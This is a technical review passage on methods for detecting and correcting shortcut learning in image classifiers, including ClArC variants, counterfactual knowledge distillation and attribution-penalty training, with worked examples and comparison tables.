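RR-ClArC was tested with three network architectures on four datasets. On images with the shortcut, it had the highest accuracy in all twelve combinations, tying with P-ClArC in one. It raised one network's accuracy on the brightened X-rays from 49.8% to 77.7%. A penalty on input gradients made no difference there, because brightness affects every pixel and the mask of irrelevant pixels had to cover the whole image. The correction was often incomplete, though. On the skin-lesion images with hidden messages, the same architecture improved from 34.9% to 57.0%,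 still well below its 74.3% on clean images. Accuracy on clean images also fell in most cases, by up to 5.5 percentage points.

### CFKD: retraining on altered images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which is a copy of an input with just enough changed to flip the model's prediction. For a smile detector, it might show the same face with a different mouth. If the mouth is the same and only a watermark has become bolder, the network was relying on the watermark. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, argue that such images can reveal what attribution maps miss, including sensitivity to size or colour and the effect of a feature's absence.

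CFKD uses these images as training data:

1. For each image, a generator produces a copy that the network assigns to the other class.
2. A teacher compares the two pictures and judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it has not, the copy joins the training set with the original label.
4. The network trains on the enlarged set.

An unsmiling face with a bold watermark would thus enter the data labeled "not smiling", a combination that was rare before. Copies in which the mouth changed would mostly add to groups that are already large, and recent versions of the method discard them. The original method, in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), kept them under their new label.

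The generator is the difficult part. Changes too small for a person to see are often enough to flip a network's prediction, but they reveal nothing about the shortcut. Bender and colleagues therefore use a diffusion model, which keeps the images realistic, and a version of the classifier with smoother gradients. The teacher can be a person who clicks through pairs of images, but in experiments it is usually an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the shortcut. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the procedure but uses a new generator and a teacher based on clusters prepared in advance, which should scale better than human feedback.

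The teacher in CFKD only needs to know the task. Nobody has to name the shortcut or mark which images contain it. CFKD can work even when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, because it creates them.

### Testing the corrected model

Anders and colleagues point out that a successful correction is hard to distinguish from damage, because it should also lower accuracy on ordinary test data, where the shortcut still works. They therefore tested networks on data in which every example contains the shortcut as well. When they could not paste the shortcut into an image, they added the direction v to the internal activations.

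For P-ClArC, the second kind of test is close to circular. Adding any amount c of the shortcut direction makes no difference after the projection:

(I − vvᵀ)(a + cv) = (I − vvᵀ)a

This holds for every v of length 1, even one that has nothing to do with the shortcut. Anders and colleagues recognised the problem and used attribution maps to check what v represented. One shortcut they studied was the rounded corners of some pictures in the class "stole", a kind of shawl. When they applied the correction at a late layer, the blue stole lost relevance and the corners gained some. Every picture with rounded corners showed the same person in the same stole, so the examples gave no way to separate the two features.

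Measuring accuracy on real images from each combination of label and shortcut avoids this circularity. Delzer and Bender use this measure in their April 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* to compare P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD on the same trained networks.

### A comparison with very little data

Delzer and Bender trained ResNet-18 networks, a common architecture for images, on five two-class tasks:

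- **Squares:** artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- **CelebA Smiling:** photographs of celebrities, with the opacity of an added watermark as the shortcut.
- **CelebA Blond:** hair colour in the same photographs, with gender as the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17:** tissue images with or without breast cancer, from two hospitals whose images differ in colour.
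- **Follicles:** the growth stage of ovarian follicles, with their size as the shortcut.

Every dataset except Follicles had 800 training and 200 validation images and came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other, which left two minority groups of 8 training and 2 validation images each. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut appeared in half of one class and was rare in the other, so there was one minority group. Follicles had 1,507 images in total and kept its natural imbalance.

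Two further methods served as comparisons, and neither uses explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a set with equally many examples from each group. Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and uses strong regularisation to stop the network from memorising the rare examples. Every method except CFKD received the true group labels. Average-group accuracy on the test data was as follows, in per cent:

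| Data | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 52.1 | 61.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 64.0 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
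| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 79.2 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network had 97.5% accuracy on the validation images but only 1.8% on its worst group in the test data. CFKD raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3%, RR-ClArC to 53.6% and Group DRO to 50.3%. Group DRO's average accuracy was much lower than RR-ClArC's because it lost accuracy on the majority groups.

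On asymmetric Camelyon17, neither RR-ClArC nor CFKD improved average accuracy, and DFR did best. RR-ClArC shifted errors between groups, raising worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 54.9%, while CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not determine why CFKD failed. The altered tissue images looked plausible to them, but only a pathologist could judge the images properly.

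Unlike the other methods, CFKD also had a teacher network trained on a balanced version of the data, without the shortcut. True group labels are privileged information too, but they describe only existing images, while the teacher could correctly label new ones. The generator made four copies of each training and validation image, or about 4,000 for most datasets, and Bender and colleagues call human feedback impractical for thousands of images. The results therefore show what CFKD can do with a good automatic teacher, but someone who could train such a teacher would often not need to correct the original network.

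The comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network has not seen before, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. On all datasets except Follicles, this left just 32 images, and the networks already classified almost all of them correctly, leaving little error to learn from. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, which the network initially classified with 81.6% accuracy, and it came second. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, because it normally trains a network from scratch but here started from one that had already memorised most of the training data.

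Bender also helped devise CFKD, so the study is not an independent test of it. The study used only one uncorrected network per dataset, always with the same architecture. The large gains on Squares and Smiling are unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

### When SpRAy has to supply the labels

True group labels are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The labels for Squares were almost perfect. For symmetric Smiling, SpRAy placed 30 images in one of the minority groups, and only 20% of them belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers outlined the clusters by hand, often after experimenting at length with the settings. They doubt that someone who did not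 already know the shortcut could have done the same.

Delzer and Bender found no clusters that matched gender in CelebA Blond. SpRAy often grouped those images by background colour, and it grouped the symmetric Camelyon17 images by a black bar that covered part of some of them. Delzer and Bender count these cases as failures because they needed labels for the intended shortcut. But the black bar appeared in only one class, and background colour was probably also correlated with the label, so SpRAy may have found unplanned shortcuts.

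The two ClArC methods reacted differently to the new labels. Their average-group accuracies, again in per cent, were:

| Data | Uncorrected | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
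| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

P-ClArC still improved every network. RR-ClArC made the Follicles network worse than before the correction and lost most of its gain on Smiling. Delzer and Bender tried many settings for each method and kept the version with the best average-group accuracy on the validation images. On Smiling, the main problem was that mislabelled validation images led them to choose a worse version. One of the 20 best versions would have done about as well as the network corrected with true labels. Poor labels can also give a wrong direction v, but this mattered less on Smiling.

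Selection was unreliable even with correct labels. When there are four groups and a minority group has two validation images, each of those images changes the average across groups by 12.5 percentage points. This affects RR-ClArC most because it has many settings and is very sensitive to them. On symmetric Squares, its score was 7.2 points higher with SpRAy labels than with true ones, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical.

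## How a penalty on attributions acts during training

P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD all begin with a trained network that already relies on a shortcut. An engineer who knows in advance which inputs should not matter can build that knowledge into the loss from the first training step. Ross and colleagues do this with an annotation mask A, a table with a row for each training example and a column for each input. The entry A_nd is 1 if input d should be irrelevant to the prediction for example n, and 0 otherwise. On an X-ray with a hospital tag, the ones would cover the tag. The loss is

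L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + μ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where ŷₙₖ is the network's probability for class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The middle term, weighted by λ, is the attribution constraint. It takes the input gradient of the log-probabilities, summed over the classes, keeps only the entries under the mask, and squares them. The last term is ordinary weight decay.

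Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because nobody knows beforehand how large a relevant input's gradient should be. It should often be small when an example is far from the boundary between classes. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the inputs marked as irrelevant, because human annotations can be imprecise. With a penalty, the model can still make some use of a wrongly marked input if this lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty.

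Using log-probabilities also keeps the penalty from almost vanishing on the most confident predictions. With two classes, let p be the probability of the first class and z the score it is computed from. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z. At p = 0.99, that factor is about 0.01, so a penalty on the gradient of p would be very small. For log p + log(1 − p), the sum in the loss above, the factor is 1 − 2p, which is −0.98 at p = 0.99. However, this factor is 0 at p = 0.5, so undecided examples add nothing to the penalty. Ross and colleagues say only that the log version worked best in practice.

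### One training step

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to follow the computation:

f(x₁, x₂) = v × max(0, u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)

Let the weights be u₁ = 1, u₂ = 3 and v = 2, and let the mask mark x₂ as irrelevant. To keep the arithmetic short, the penalty here is on the gradient of the output itself rather than of log-probabilities. For the input (1, 1), one step goes as follows:

1. Predict. The hidden unit has the value 4 and the output is 8, which the ordinary loss compares with the label.
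2. Differentiate the output with respect to the inputs. The result is (vu₁, vu₂) = (2, 6).
3. Apply the mask, which leaves (0, 6).
4. Square the result and multiply by λ. This adds 36λ to the loss.
5. Differentiate the total loss with respect to the parameters, and move each parameter a small step downhill.

The first three steps produce a post-hoc explanation, and only the fifth changes the network. The penalty is λ(vu₂)², so its derivative is 2λv²u₂ = 24λ with respect to u₂, 2λvu₂² = 36λ with respect to v, and 0 with respect to u₁. Gradient descent therefore lowers both weights on the path from x₂ to the output. Lowering v also weakens the effect of x₁, which reaches the output through the same weight, but if x₁ helps to predict the label, gradient descent on the ordinary loss will raise u₁ to compensate.

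Unannotated examples have a row of zeros in A, so they add nothing to the penalty. Ross and colleagues tested how many annotations they needed on tiny colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules. Without the penalty, the network always learned the rule about the four corner pixels. Penalising the corners made it switch to the other rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data. When every batch contained annotated examples, 50 were enough.

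### Differentiating twice

The fifth step differentiates something that is already a derivative. This technique, double backpropagation, is much older than attribution constraints. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, used it to train networks whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. Their loss for one example is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖∂ℓ/∂x‖²

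This penalises sensitivity to every input alike. Ross and colleagues cite it as the precedent for their own penalty, which adds a mask that lets a person specify which sensitivities are unwanted. If the mask is all ones, the two penalties have much the same effect.

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes how the second differentiation works. Computing an input gradient takes a forward pass and a backward pass through the layers. The two passes, placed end to end, form a network of twice the depth whose output is the penalty. Ordinary backpropagation through this network gives the penalty's derivatives with respect to θ.

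Etmann also counts passes through single layers, which take up most of the computing time. For a network with L layers, an ordinary training step needs 2L − 1 of them. Drucker and Le Cun's penalty needs only 4L − 1, because it can reuse part of the ordinary backward pass. A penalty on some other derivative, such as that of the summed log-probabilities, generally needs 5L − 2. With 16 layers the counts are 31, 63 and 78, so a masked gradient penalty should make training take about two and a half times as long. The ratio hardly depends on the size of the network. Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, give a general method that likewise needs a constant multiple of the computation for an ordinary gradient.

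A network built from units like max(0, z), known as ReLUs, is linear in patches, so its input gradient is constant within a patch and jumps at the edges. Etmann shows that training can still reduce the penalty, because the gradient within a patch depends on the weights, as vu₂ does in the example. The penalty's derivative with respect to the weights is therefore not zero everywhere. The jumps remain, but averaging over a batch of examples smooths them.

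### The price of the penalty and the return on it

A linear model with two inputs shows what the penalty does to accuracy. Suppose that the target y and both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The first input x₁ has a correlation of 0.8 with y, and this will hold wherever the model is used. The second input x₂ is a shortcut that equals y exactly in the training data. The input gradient with respect to x₂ is simply the weight w₂, so the penalised loss is

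E(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)² + λw₂²

For any given w₂, the best choice of the other weight is w₁ = 0.8(1 − w₂), because x₁ only has to account for the part of y that x₂ leaves over. The training error is then 0.36(1 − w₂)². Minimising 0.36(1 − w₂)² + λw₂² gives

w₂ = 0.36 / (0.36 + λ)

If x₂ later becomes random noise with the same variance, the error is 1 − 1.6w₁ + w₁² + w₂². For three values of λ, the results are:

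| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Error on training data | Error when x₂ is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 3.6 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Without the penalty, the model ignores x₁ and fits the training data perfectly. Under the shift its error is 2, which is worse than always predicting 0 (an error of 1). As λ grows, the training error and the error under the shift both approach 0.36, the error of the best model that uses x₁ alone.

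The penalty can only raise the training error, because the unpenalised model already has the lowest possible training error. It raises the error by the same amount on test data in which the shortcut still works. The penalty reduces error only in cases where the shortcut fails, so its value depends on how common these are. With λ = 3.6, the average error is lower than without the penalty if the shortcut fails in more than about 15% of cases. With λ = 0.36, the break-even point is about 7%.

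Ordinary weight decay of the same strength does not achieve this. If λ = 3.6 multiplies w₁² + w₂² instead of w₂² alone, the weights are w₁ = 0.14 and w₂ = 0.19. Both have shrunk, but the shortcut's weight is still the larger. The error is 0.49 on the training data and 0.83 under the shift.

Reliance on the shortcut declines gradually in this example, and Ross and colleagues saw something similar with their coloured pictures. As they raised λ and annotated more examples, the network used a mixture of both rules over a wide range of settings. A penalty can therefore have some effect without removing the shortcut. The example is also easier than most real problems, because the mask covers the whole shortcut. If the data included an unmarked copy of x₂, the model could keep using the shortcut, as it could after a column is deleted.

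### When the gradient is zero but the input matters

In a linear model the input gradient is a complete description of how the output depends on an input. In a network it can be zero for an input that matters, because of saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2, the input that *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses for the same function, the gradient is 0. Yet the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x fell to 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, does not help, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out, since 2 × 0 is still 0. Integrated gradients with a reference of 0 give the right answer. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1.

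A zero input gradient can make an explanation misleading, but it does more harm in a penalty, because the penalty then has no effect on training. Suppose that the network's output is v × f(x), where v is a trainable weight and x is the shortcut. At x = 2, where f is flat, the penalty on the input gradient is λ(v × 0)², which is 0 for every v, so it has no effect on v. The penalty on the integrated gradient is λv², and its derivative, 2λv, pushes v towards 0. If a watermark is bold enough to reach the flat region in every training image, a penalty on input gradients could be zero throughout training even though the network depends entirely on the watermark. Penalising the gradients of log-probabilities avoids saturation in the final conversion of scores to probabilities, but not in earlier layers.

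### Expected gradients

Penalising integrated gradients directly is slow, because each attribution takes many gradient computations and training needs attributions at every step. Erion and colleagues cite an experiment in which this penalty made training up to 30 times slower, even though the backward pass covered only part of the network. They designed expected gradients to reduce this computation and to avoid depending on a single reference input.

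They start by averaging integrated gradients over references x′ drawn from the training data D:

EGᵢ(x) = E over x′ of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα ]

An integral from 0 to 1 is the same as an average over a number α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The integral can therefore become part of the expectation:

EGᵢ(x) = E over x′ and α of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

To estimate this, one draws a random training example and a random point on the line between it and x, and computes a single input gradient there. Such an estimate is noisy. For the saturated function, suppose half of the training examples have x = 0, half have x = 2, and the input is 2. If the reference is 2, the estimate is 0. If the reference is 0, the estimate is 2 when α is below ½ and 0 when it is above. A single estimate is thus 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the average is ½. This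 average equals the output for this input, 1, minus the average output over the training data, ½, so expected gradients satisfy their own version of completeness.

Scores from a single randomly drawn reference are so noisy that they would be nearly useless as an explanation. Erion and colleagues found on synthetic data that the scores settled down after 100 to 200 draws. In training, however, one draw per example can be enough, because the errors from random references largely cancel over thousands of steps, just as the errors from using small batches do. One draw was enough in their image experiments, though they used 10 for gene data and all 100 training examples for a small set of patients. They take the references from the current batch by pairing each example with another one in it, so they don't need to load extra data.

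This argument needs a qualification when the penalty squares the scores, because the average of a square is larger than the square of an average. In the two-feature model, the expected gradient for x₂ is w₂x₂, whose square averages w₂² over the data. A single draw is w₂(x₂ − x₂′), whose square averages 2w₂², so using one draw has the same effect as doubling λ. In a network the difference is not a constant factor, but it probably helps, because positive and negative contributions can cancel to give an average of zero, while the squared draws average zero only if practically every draw is zero.

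With one reference, expected gradients adds only one gradient call to each training step, although the penalty still requires the second differentiation. Its main advantage over integrated gradients is that it needs less computation. The two methods scored similarly in Erion and colleagues' benchmark of attribution quality. On a test that masks the features with the most positive attributions, for example, expected gradients scored 3.61 and integrated gradients 3.54, compared with −0.05 for random attributions.

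Expected gradients can still miss saturation. They detect it in the example because some training examples have x = 0. If x were above 1 in every training example, the function would be flat along every line between two of them, and the expected gradient would also be 0. The network would still fail on new data with x = 0.

Both kinds of gradient can also enter penalties that need no mask, such as one that favours smooth or sparse attributions.

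### Contextual decomposition and the argument about speed

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, avoid double backpropagation altogether by penalising a different attribution. Contextual decomposition takes a group S of inputs, such as the pixels of a coloured patch on a picture of a skin lesion, and splits the network's class scores g(x) into two parts:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

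Here β is the group's contribution and γ is everything else. The computation starts at the input and carries both parts forward one layer at a time. For the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with only x₂ in the group, β is w₂x₂ and γ is w₁x₁. Nonlinear layers need special rules for dividing their output between the two parts.

Contextual decomposition explanation penalization, or CDEP, adds the following term to the cross-entropy:

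λ Σᵢ Σ_S ‖β(xᵢ, S) − target‖₁

The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. The target is the importance that a person thinks the group should have, which is zero for the patch. Because CDEP scores groups, it can encode some preferences that a mask cannot. In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit indicated its class. Colour, the unwanted feature, and shape, the wanted one, were in the same pixels, so no mask could separate them. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape, and did not penalise those of groups of pixels.

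They also claim that CDEP is often orders of magnitude faster than gradient penalties and needs much less memory. The attribution comes out of the forward pass, so training needs only the usual single backward pass. If the early layers of the network are frozen, no derivatives for them are necessary either. But their own measurements on a small digit network, with nothing frozen, do not show this advantage:

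| | No penalty | Input gradients | Expected gradients | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per pass through the data | 4.7 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| Peak memory (GB) | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.068 |

The input-gradient penalty took 2.4 times as long as ordinary training, close to what Etmann's count predicts. CDEP was slower and used the most memory. Rieger and colleagues expect these ratios to change with the network and the batch size. They report that expected gradients were too slow and needed too much memory to run on their skin-cancer images, for which they used a much larger network.

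Erion and colleagues disputed this. They downloaded Rieger and colleagues' code, trained the whole network on the same skin-cancer images, and found that both gradient penalties ran faster than CDEP and used less memory. With CDEP, they could fit only four images at a time on their graphics card, fewer than with either gradient penalty. They think CDEP had looked fast because Rieger and colleagues had frozen all but the last layers and computed the attributions through the frozen layers in advance. Erion and colleagues also suspect that the original comparison may have used too many references for expected gradients.

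Each team compared its own method with a rival's, and the results are compatible. CDEP is slower when the whole network is being trained and can be faster when most of it is frozen. Erion and colleagues attribute the second result to preprocessing rather than to CDEP itself, which seems a little harsh, because CDEP's design makes the preprocessing possible. Its decomposition runs forward, so the part that passes through the frozen layers never changes and can be computed in advance, whereas a gradient with respect to the pixels has to pass back through those layers at every training step. Erion and colleagues do concede that CDEP will probably be more efficient when only a few groups of features need scores, only part of the network is being trained, and decomposition rules exist for the network's layers. If a penalty needs a score for every input, CDEP would require an extra forward pass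 for each input, which is impractical for images.

Computing demands can also distort comparisons of accuracy. Because of memory limits, Rieger and colleagues ran the input-gradient penalty on the skin-cancer images with small batches and a very low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings. The penalised network did worse than one with no penalty. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) tested both methods on similar images and found that the same penalty left accuracy almost unchanged. The poor result may therefore have come from the settings rather than the penalty.

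### Choosing the penalty weight

Engineers usually choose a setting like λ by training with several values and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. This goes wrong when the validation data also contain the shortcut. In the two-feature example, the validation errors for λ = 0, 0.36 and 3.6 would be 0, 0.09 and 0.30, so the engineer would pick λ = 0, the worst choice under the shift.

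Ross and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring validation accuracy and raising λ until the cross-entropy and the attribution penalty are roughly equal. In most of their experiments this meant λ = 1,000. If λ is too small, the penalty cannot steer training away from the shortcut. If it is far too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than guessing. When they varied λ, accuracy on test data without the confound was highest where the two terms were similar at the start of training, and changing λ by a factor of ten from there made little difference.

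The rule of balancing the terms needs no clean data, and it corrects for the units of the inputs. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the gradient with respect to it 100 times smaller and the squared penalty 10,000 times smaller, so a fixed λ could work with one unit and fail with the other.

Making the error and penalty terms equal is a reasonable way to choose a first λ to try, but a poor way to settle on a final value, because equal terms don't show how much the model still relies on the shortcut. In the two-feature example, the terms are equal after training when λ = 0.36. Half of the weight on the shortcut remains, and the error under the shift is 0.77, about twice the error with λ = 3.6. If the terms are compared at the start of training instead, the λ that makes them equal depends on the starting weights. With both weights at 0.1, the error is 0.676 and the penalty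 is 0.01λ, so the rule gives λ ≈ 68, which removes the shortcut almost completely. With both at 0.5, the error is 0.10 and the penalty is 0.25λ, so it gives λ = 0.4. For a model that already fits the training data perfectly by using the shortcut, it gives λ = 0.

Erion and colleagues chose λ differently for their smoothness penalty on photographs. They set a limit on the loss of accuracy and took the λ that gave the smoothest attributions within it. With a limit of 10%, they chose λ = 0.001, and accuracy fell from 93% to 85%. With a limit of 1%, they chose λ = 0.0001, and accuracy was 92.5%. At somewhat higher values of λ, the network broke down completely. To remove a shortcut this way, the limit would have to cover everything that the shortcut contributes to accuracy. An engineer would rarely know that contribution in advance, and a limit that is too small leaves part of the shortcut in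 place.

The best solution is a validation set in which the shortcut does not work, if an engineer can collect one. Otherwise, the engineer can measure reliance on the marked input by scrambling it in the ordinary validation data and checking how much the error rises. In the two-feature example, scrambling x₂ multiplies the error by 8.6 at λ = 0.36 and by only 1.3 at λ = 3.6, so λ = 0.36 is too small. Scrambling works well for a column in a table but is less reliable for a watermark or a patch of colour, because editing an image can raise the error by itself.

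## What the constraint can ask of a model

Whatever the penalty weight, the form of the penalty determines which models it favours. Erion and colleagues write the loss as L(θ; X, y) + λΩ(Φ(θ, X)), where Ω can be any differentiable function of the attributions. Let φₙᵢ be the attribution of feature i for example n. The penalty of Ross and colleagues then has the general form

Ω_mask = Σₙ Σᵢ Aₙᵢ φₙᵢ²

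One penalty rewards a model for giving no attribution to the marked inputs. It requires more knowledge than the other penalties in this section, because someone has to mark those inputs in the mask A. Setting a target score other than zero requires even more, although in recent work a language model supplies the targets. The other penalties set no target for any particular feature. They constrain how the attributions relate to one another, so they require only general knowledge about the data, or none.

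### Similar attributions for neighbours

In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so their effects on the output should be similar. Erion and colleagues express this as the total variation of the attribution map, where r and c are the row and column of a pixel:

Ω_pixel = Σ over images Σ over r, c of |φ(r+1, c) − φ(r, c)| + |φ(r, c+1) − φ(r, c)|

A speckled attribution map has a higher total variation than one with a few even patches. A network could also lower the total variation by scaling down all its class scores, which shrinks the attributions but leaves the predicted class unchanged. To prevent this, Erion and colleagues divide each map by its standard deviation before computing its total variation.

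Genes have no rows and columns, but biologists have mapped which of them work together. The penalty for gene data uses a graph in which Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between genes i and j:

Ω_graph = Σ over pairs i, j of Wᵢⱼ(φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)² = φ̄ᵀL_Gφ̄

Here φ̄ᵢ is the average size of gene i's attribution over all N examples, (1/N) Σₙ |φₙᵢ|. The graph Laplacian L_G is D − W, where the diagonal matrix D holds each gene's total link strength. The penalty is zero when linked genes have equal attributions.

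Because the graph penalty squares the differences, it is larger for a sharp jump than for a gradual change of the same total size. If attribution rises from 0 to 1 along a chain of features, the squared penalty is 1 for a single jump but only 0.1 for ten steps of 0.1. Total variation is 1 in both cases, so it is better suited to sharp edges, such as the outline of an object.

### Attribution on few features

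Someone who wants a model that needs only a few laboratory tests can ask for the opposite pattern. The obvious penalty is the sum of the attributions' absolute values, known as an L1 penalty, but it is partly a penalty on size. With four features, the attributions (1, 0, 0, 0) cost 1, while ⅛ on every feature costs only ½, although the first pattern is the sparse one. Erion and colleagues therefore use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For p features it is

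G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (2p Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ)

and the penalty is Ω_sparse = −2G, so training raises G. Doubling every attribution leaves G unchanged. They tested this penalty on samples of 100 patients, where data are scarce.

Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, uses entropy for the same purpose. SHAP is a widely used method for estimating Shapley values. Dividing the absolute SHAP values of one example by their sum gives shares qₙᵢ that add up to 1, and the penalty is

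Ω_entropy = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ qₙᵢ log qₙᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one feature has all of the attribution and highest when all features have equal shares. To use either penalty, someone only needs to know that few features should matter, not which ones.

The Gini penalty uses φ̄, an average over all examples, whereas entropy is computed within each example. The average can hide the fact that every prediction depends on a single input. Suppose a model relies on a different single feature for each of four patients. The average attributions are equal, so G is 0. The entropy for each patient is also 0, but for entropy that value means complete concentration.

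### Stability across examples

Saadallah adds a second penalty, which is meant to give similar examples similar explanations:

Ω_stability = 2 / (N(N − 1)p) × Σₙ Σₘ Σᵢ |φₙᵢ − φₘᵢ|, with m ≠ n

The formula includes all pairs of examples, however different they are, so the penalty is lowest when every example has the same SHAP values. Because SHAP values satisfy completeness, the model would then make the same prediction for every example. In a linear model, φₙᵢ − φₘᵢ is wᵢ(xₙᵢ − xₘᵢ), so the penalty is ordinary weight shrinkage, a sum of the |wᵢ|, each multiplied by how much its feature varies. Multiplying each term by a measure of how similar the two examples are would fit the stated aim better, but it would require a definition of similarity.

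### Concentrating or spreading reliance

People call a model more interpretable when its attribution map is smooth and also when it uses few features, but these two properties conflict. Consider a linear model with four inputs and an output of 1, where each attribution is the amount the output falls when that input is set to its reference value. The total variation penalty below treats the features as a row of pixels, and the graph penalty treats them as two linked pairs (first with second, third with fourth).

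| Attributions | Total variation | Graph penalty | Gini | Entropy | Output without the largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½, 0, 0) | ½ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | ½ |
| (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | ¾ |

A sparsity constraint favours the first row, where the model depends entirely on one input, and the smoothness constraint favours the last row. The graph constraint does not distinguish between the second and third rows, because it spreads reliance only among linked features. If the first two features came from the same blood sample, a model in the second row would still fail when that sample was lost.

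In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir (2008) wanted classifiers that keep working when some inputs are missing. They point out that sparsity makes a classifier more vulnerable to this, while a dense classifier can "hedge" its bets. Training for prediction alone can make a network's attention, the weights it uses to combine its inputs, too sharp or too uniform. *SPEAR* (2026) controls both extremes by adding penalties on the attention's concentration and smoothness.

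Spread attributions are also weaker evidence of robustness in a network than in a linear model. For the function x₁x₂, integrated gradients gave both inputs the same score, yet the output drops to 0 if either input is 0. A model can therefore need all of its inputs even when attribution is spread evenly across them.

### Smoother attributions on photographs

The smoothness penalty, which used expected gradients, cut accuracy from 93% to 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Erion and colleagues also tested the networks on images with random noise added to every pixel, though they had not trained them on noisy images. At high noise levels, the penalised networks were more than twice as accurate as the ordinary ones. Penalising the total variation of plain input gradients did not produce this improvement.

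This is evidence that the penalty changed the networks' behaviour as well as their maps. The linear example suggests why the penalty helps. Independent noise of variance σ² on each input gives an output variance of σ² if all the weight is on one input, but σ²/4 if four inputs share it equally, because the errors partly cancel. Pixel noise is therefore a favourable test for a smoothness constraint. The result gives little reason to expect the same protection against a watermark, because a watermark covers many neighbouring pixels and a perfectly smooth map can lie entirely on it, or on the background.

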